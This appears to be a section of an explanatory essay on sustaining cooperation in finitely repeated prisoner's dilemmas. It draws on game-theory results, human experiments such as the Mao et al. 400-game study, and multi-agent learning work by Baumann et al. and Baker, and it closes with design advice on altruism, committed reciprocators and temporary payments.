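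Kreps and colleagues prove that, excluding equilibria that another equilibrium improves on, defection occurs only in a limited number of final rounds, however long the game is. In the standard matrix, the limit is 3 + 6/q rounds. With q = 0.1, that is 63 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds the players cooperate for at least the first 937. In a game of 50 rounds, the limit does not guarantee any cooperation, but Kreps and colleagues note that it is loose and that defection may start much later than it implies.

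The committed player has to reciprocate, because player 2 would have no reason to cooperate with a player it thought might be an unconditional cooperator. A taste for mutual cooperation is also less dependable than a commitment to tit-for-tat. In a second model, each player thinks the other may enjoy mutual cooperation enough not to defect on a cooperator. Long cooperation is then one equilibrium, but constant defection can be another. If only one player's tastes are in doubt, both players always defect.

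In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested this theory directly in the laboratory and concluded that it appears to predict behaviour well. But laboratory sessions are short, and with more time selfish players might learn to defect earlier and earlier. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reviewed earlier experiments and described the evidence on whether cooperation falls with experience as inconclusive.

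Mao, Dworkin and colleagues ran a much longer test in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). Over 20 weekdays, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games each, with a new random partner for every game. The payoffs were T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 1. For about a week, people defected earlier and earlier in the final rounds. The pattern then stabilised, and the overall cooperation rate stayed above 84 per cent throughout.

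After the first week, about 40 per cent of the players (36 of 94) played at least 80 per cent of their games by cooperating until their partner defected. These committed cooperators earned significantly less than the others on every day after the first. Most of the other players cooperated at first and defected near the end. Mao and colleagues then simulated selfish players who learned from their past opponents. Without committed cooperators, the simulated players eventually defected from the first round. With 40 per cent committed, cooperation remained stable for at least 4,000 games. The critical share for stable cooperation was about 10 per cent.

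A short calculation gives the same critical share. Suppose a share q of players cooperate until their partner defects, and everyone else defects from the first round. A selfish player that waits until the last round to defect earns 18 points more against a committed cooperator than an immediate defector would, because it gets 5 instead of 3 in nine rounds. Against an immediate defector, it earns 2 points less. Waiting therefore pays if 18q > 2(1 − q), or q > 0.1. For a game of N rounds, the condition is

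q > (P − S)/((P − S) + (N − 1)(R − P)).

In the standard matrix, this is about 5 per cent for ten rounds. The same reasoning helps explain the round in which defection settled in the experiment. When 40 per cent of players are committed cooperators, a selfish player gains by waiting until the last round to defect if the other selfish players start defecting in round 8, but not if they start in round 9. The people who were not committed cooperators started defecting in round 8.2 on average.

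Mao and colleagues did not establish why the committed players cooperated. In a survey, some mentioned their partner's welfare, some fairness or guilt, and some their own long-term interest, while others gave no reason. The players could also have worked out that they were meeting the same people repeatedly, which may have given them a further incentive to cooperate. As long as the committed players keep reciprocating, their motives make no difference to selfish players deciding when to defect. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* offers an evolutionary model of where committed players come from.

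### Preferences that grow through cooperation

Committed players alone don't stop selfish players from defecting near the end. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Dynamic Games*, show how cooperation could last through a known final round if cooperating makes players more altruistic. In their model, each round of unbroken cooperation shifts the players' objectives towards the average payoff of the group, and any defection returns them to self-interest.

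Suppose two players start out selfish in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and each round of cooperation moves a player's objective a tenth of the remaining way from its own payoff to the average of both players' payoffs. After seven rounds, each player's altruism weight, the weight on the other's payoff relative to its own, is 0.35. This is just above the 0.33 needed to cooperate in a single round. In a game of eight or more rounds, the players can cooperate to the end, because repeated-game incentives support cooperation in the first seven rounds and altruism supports it from the eighth on. In a seven-round game, the weight reaches only 0.31 before the last round, so both players defect in that round and, by backward induction, in every earlier one.

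One extra round can thus make the difference between full cooperation and none. This theoretical result requires both players to foresee how their preferences will change.

### What remains when one support is withdrawn

People can remain somewhat cooperative after the original incentive to cooperate is gone. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand had some people play repeated games long enough to support cooperation, and others play games too short to support it. Those who had played the long games were then more generous in one-shot games with strangers. The incentives had apparently created a habit that worked like a preference, but the one-shot games followed immediately, so the experiment could not show how long the habit lasts.

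Adding an incentive can also weaken an existing preference. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polania-Reyes, 2012) surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives often displaced moral or altruistic motives, though they sometimes strengthened them. An incentive can signal distrust from the person who set it, or make a moral decision look like a purchase. In a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, parents collected their children late from day care more often after the centres introduced a fine, and continued to do so after the centres dropped it.

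Something similar can happen in an artificial learner, even without resentment of the incentive. If payments during training already make cooperation the best choice, the learner may never develop any concern for its partner, and it may stop cooperating when the payments end.

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) tested this by switching such payments off. Two simple learners played one of three games while a planning agent watched their moves and added or subtracted up to 3 points. The planner learned to set these payments by predicting their effect on the learners' next updates, much as LOLA does. After 4,000 rounds of training, the researchers removed the planner and let the learners continue for another 4,000. The table shows how often both learners cooperated.

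| Game | T, R, P, S | Never any planner | With planner | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.5, 3, 1, 2 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation survived only in the stag hunt, where cooperating with a cooperator is the best choice even without payments. The result for chicken varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

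The planner rewarded cooperation at first. Once cooperation was common, punishing defection became cheaper, and the planner paid out less and less because the learners rarely defected. A designer who saw payments close to zero might conclude that the learners no longer needed them, but in the prisoner's dilemma the threat of punishment was still sustaining cooperation.

With the right preference, temporary payments could be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose the learners in this prisoner's dilemma had an aversion to being ahead (β = 0.5) but none to being behind. Defecting on a cooperator would then be worth 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 to them, and the other values would not change. These are the payoffs of the stag hunt in the table, so learners with this preference should keep cooperating after the planner is removed, as the stag-hunt learners did.

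Baumann and colleagues' learners each had a single parameter that set their probability of cooperating, so they could not learn to reciprocate. Agents with memory might have learned to reciprocate while the payments lasted, and that reciprocity could have sustained cooperation after the payments stopped.

### Training with preferences and testing without them

Baker's agents developed reciprocity while training with shared rewards, and mostly kept cooperating when tested with purely selfish payoffs. Baker suggests that noisy readings of the reward shares left each agent unsure whether its partner had a stake in its success, which gave it a reason to watch the partner's behaviour and respond. Selfish learners that always defect don't see enough variety in each other's behaviour to make watching worthwhile.

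Baker varied the amount of noise and how evenly the agents shared rewards. More uncertainty produced reciprocity sooner. When teammates always shared rewards almost equally and knew it, reciprocity never emerged. An agent whose teammate has the same interests has little reason to learn how to deal with a defector. Baker also found that reciprocity depended on agents having different information and on practising against earlier versions of the policies.

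The agents also learned to use what they had seen partners do to others. In groups of three, random pairs played a prisoner's dilemma while the third agent watched. Baker kept one trained agent out of the game until the last round, when it met a partner that had always cooperated or always defected with the other agent. It usually cooperated with the cooperators and defected against the defectors. In a harder test, an agent had to distinguish a partner it had cooperated with from one that always defected. It cooperated more often with its old partner, by up to 60 per cent in some runs, but was far from perfect at telling the two apart.

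The agents probably kept cooperating without the shared rewards because reciprocity also benefits a selfish agent when its partners reciprocate. In the two-agent game, the grim-trigger threshold is 0.5 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.67, both well below the δ of 0.9 used in training. Preferences helped the agents find an equilibrium that repeated-game incentives could then support. But Baker switched the preferences off only for testing, whereas Baumann and colleagues' learners kept learning after the payments stopped. Baker's results therefore do not establish that the cooperation would survive long training on selfish rewards alone.

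### Choosing a combination

When agents can only cooperate or defect, moderate altruism can add a margin of safety to reciprocity, provided the agents still carry out some credible punishment. When they can cooperate to different degrees, a designer should have a scripted partner defect and compare how much agents with and without altruism still give it. If altruism reduces the punishment by a larger proportion than it reduces the temptation to defect, the designer can set the punishment by rule or reduce the altruism. Such a rule requires reliable detection of defection, because the agent will punish even when its preferences would have led it to forgive.

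Adding committed reciprocators makes sense when selfish agents will play for a known number of rounds. The share of reciprocators should be well above the critical value, since selfish agents need time to learn that reciprocators are common enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The designer also has to prevent selection for higher payoffs from removing the reciprocators, since the committed players in Mao and colleagues' experiment earned less than the others.

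Temporary payments are suitable when mutual cooperation will be an equilibrium after they end, either because the agents reciprocate and δ is high enough or because they prefer to cooperate with cooperators. Before ending the payments, the designer should switch them off in a copy of the system and let its agents keep learning. If cooperation declines in the copy, the designer can keep the threat of punishment in place, which may take few resources while defection is rare.

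Training with random and uncertain preferences suits agents that will later play repeated games whose payoffs and δ support reciprocity. For a single anonymous encounter, a designer still needs agents whose final objective gives enough weight to the partner or to cooperation itself.
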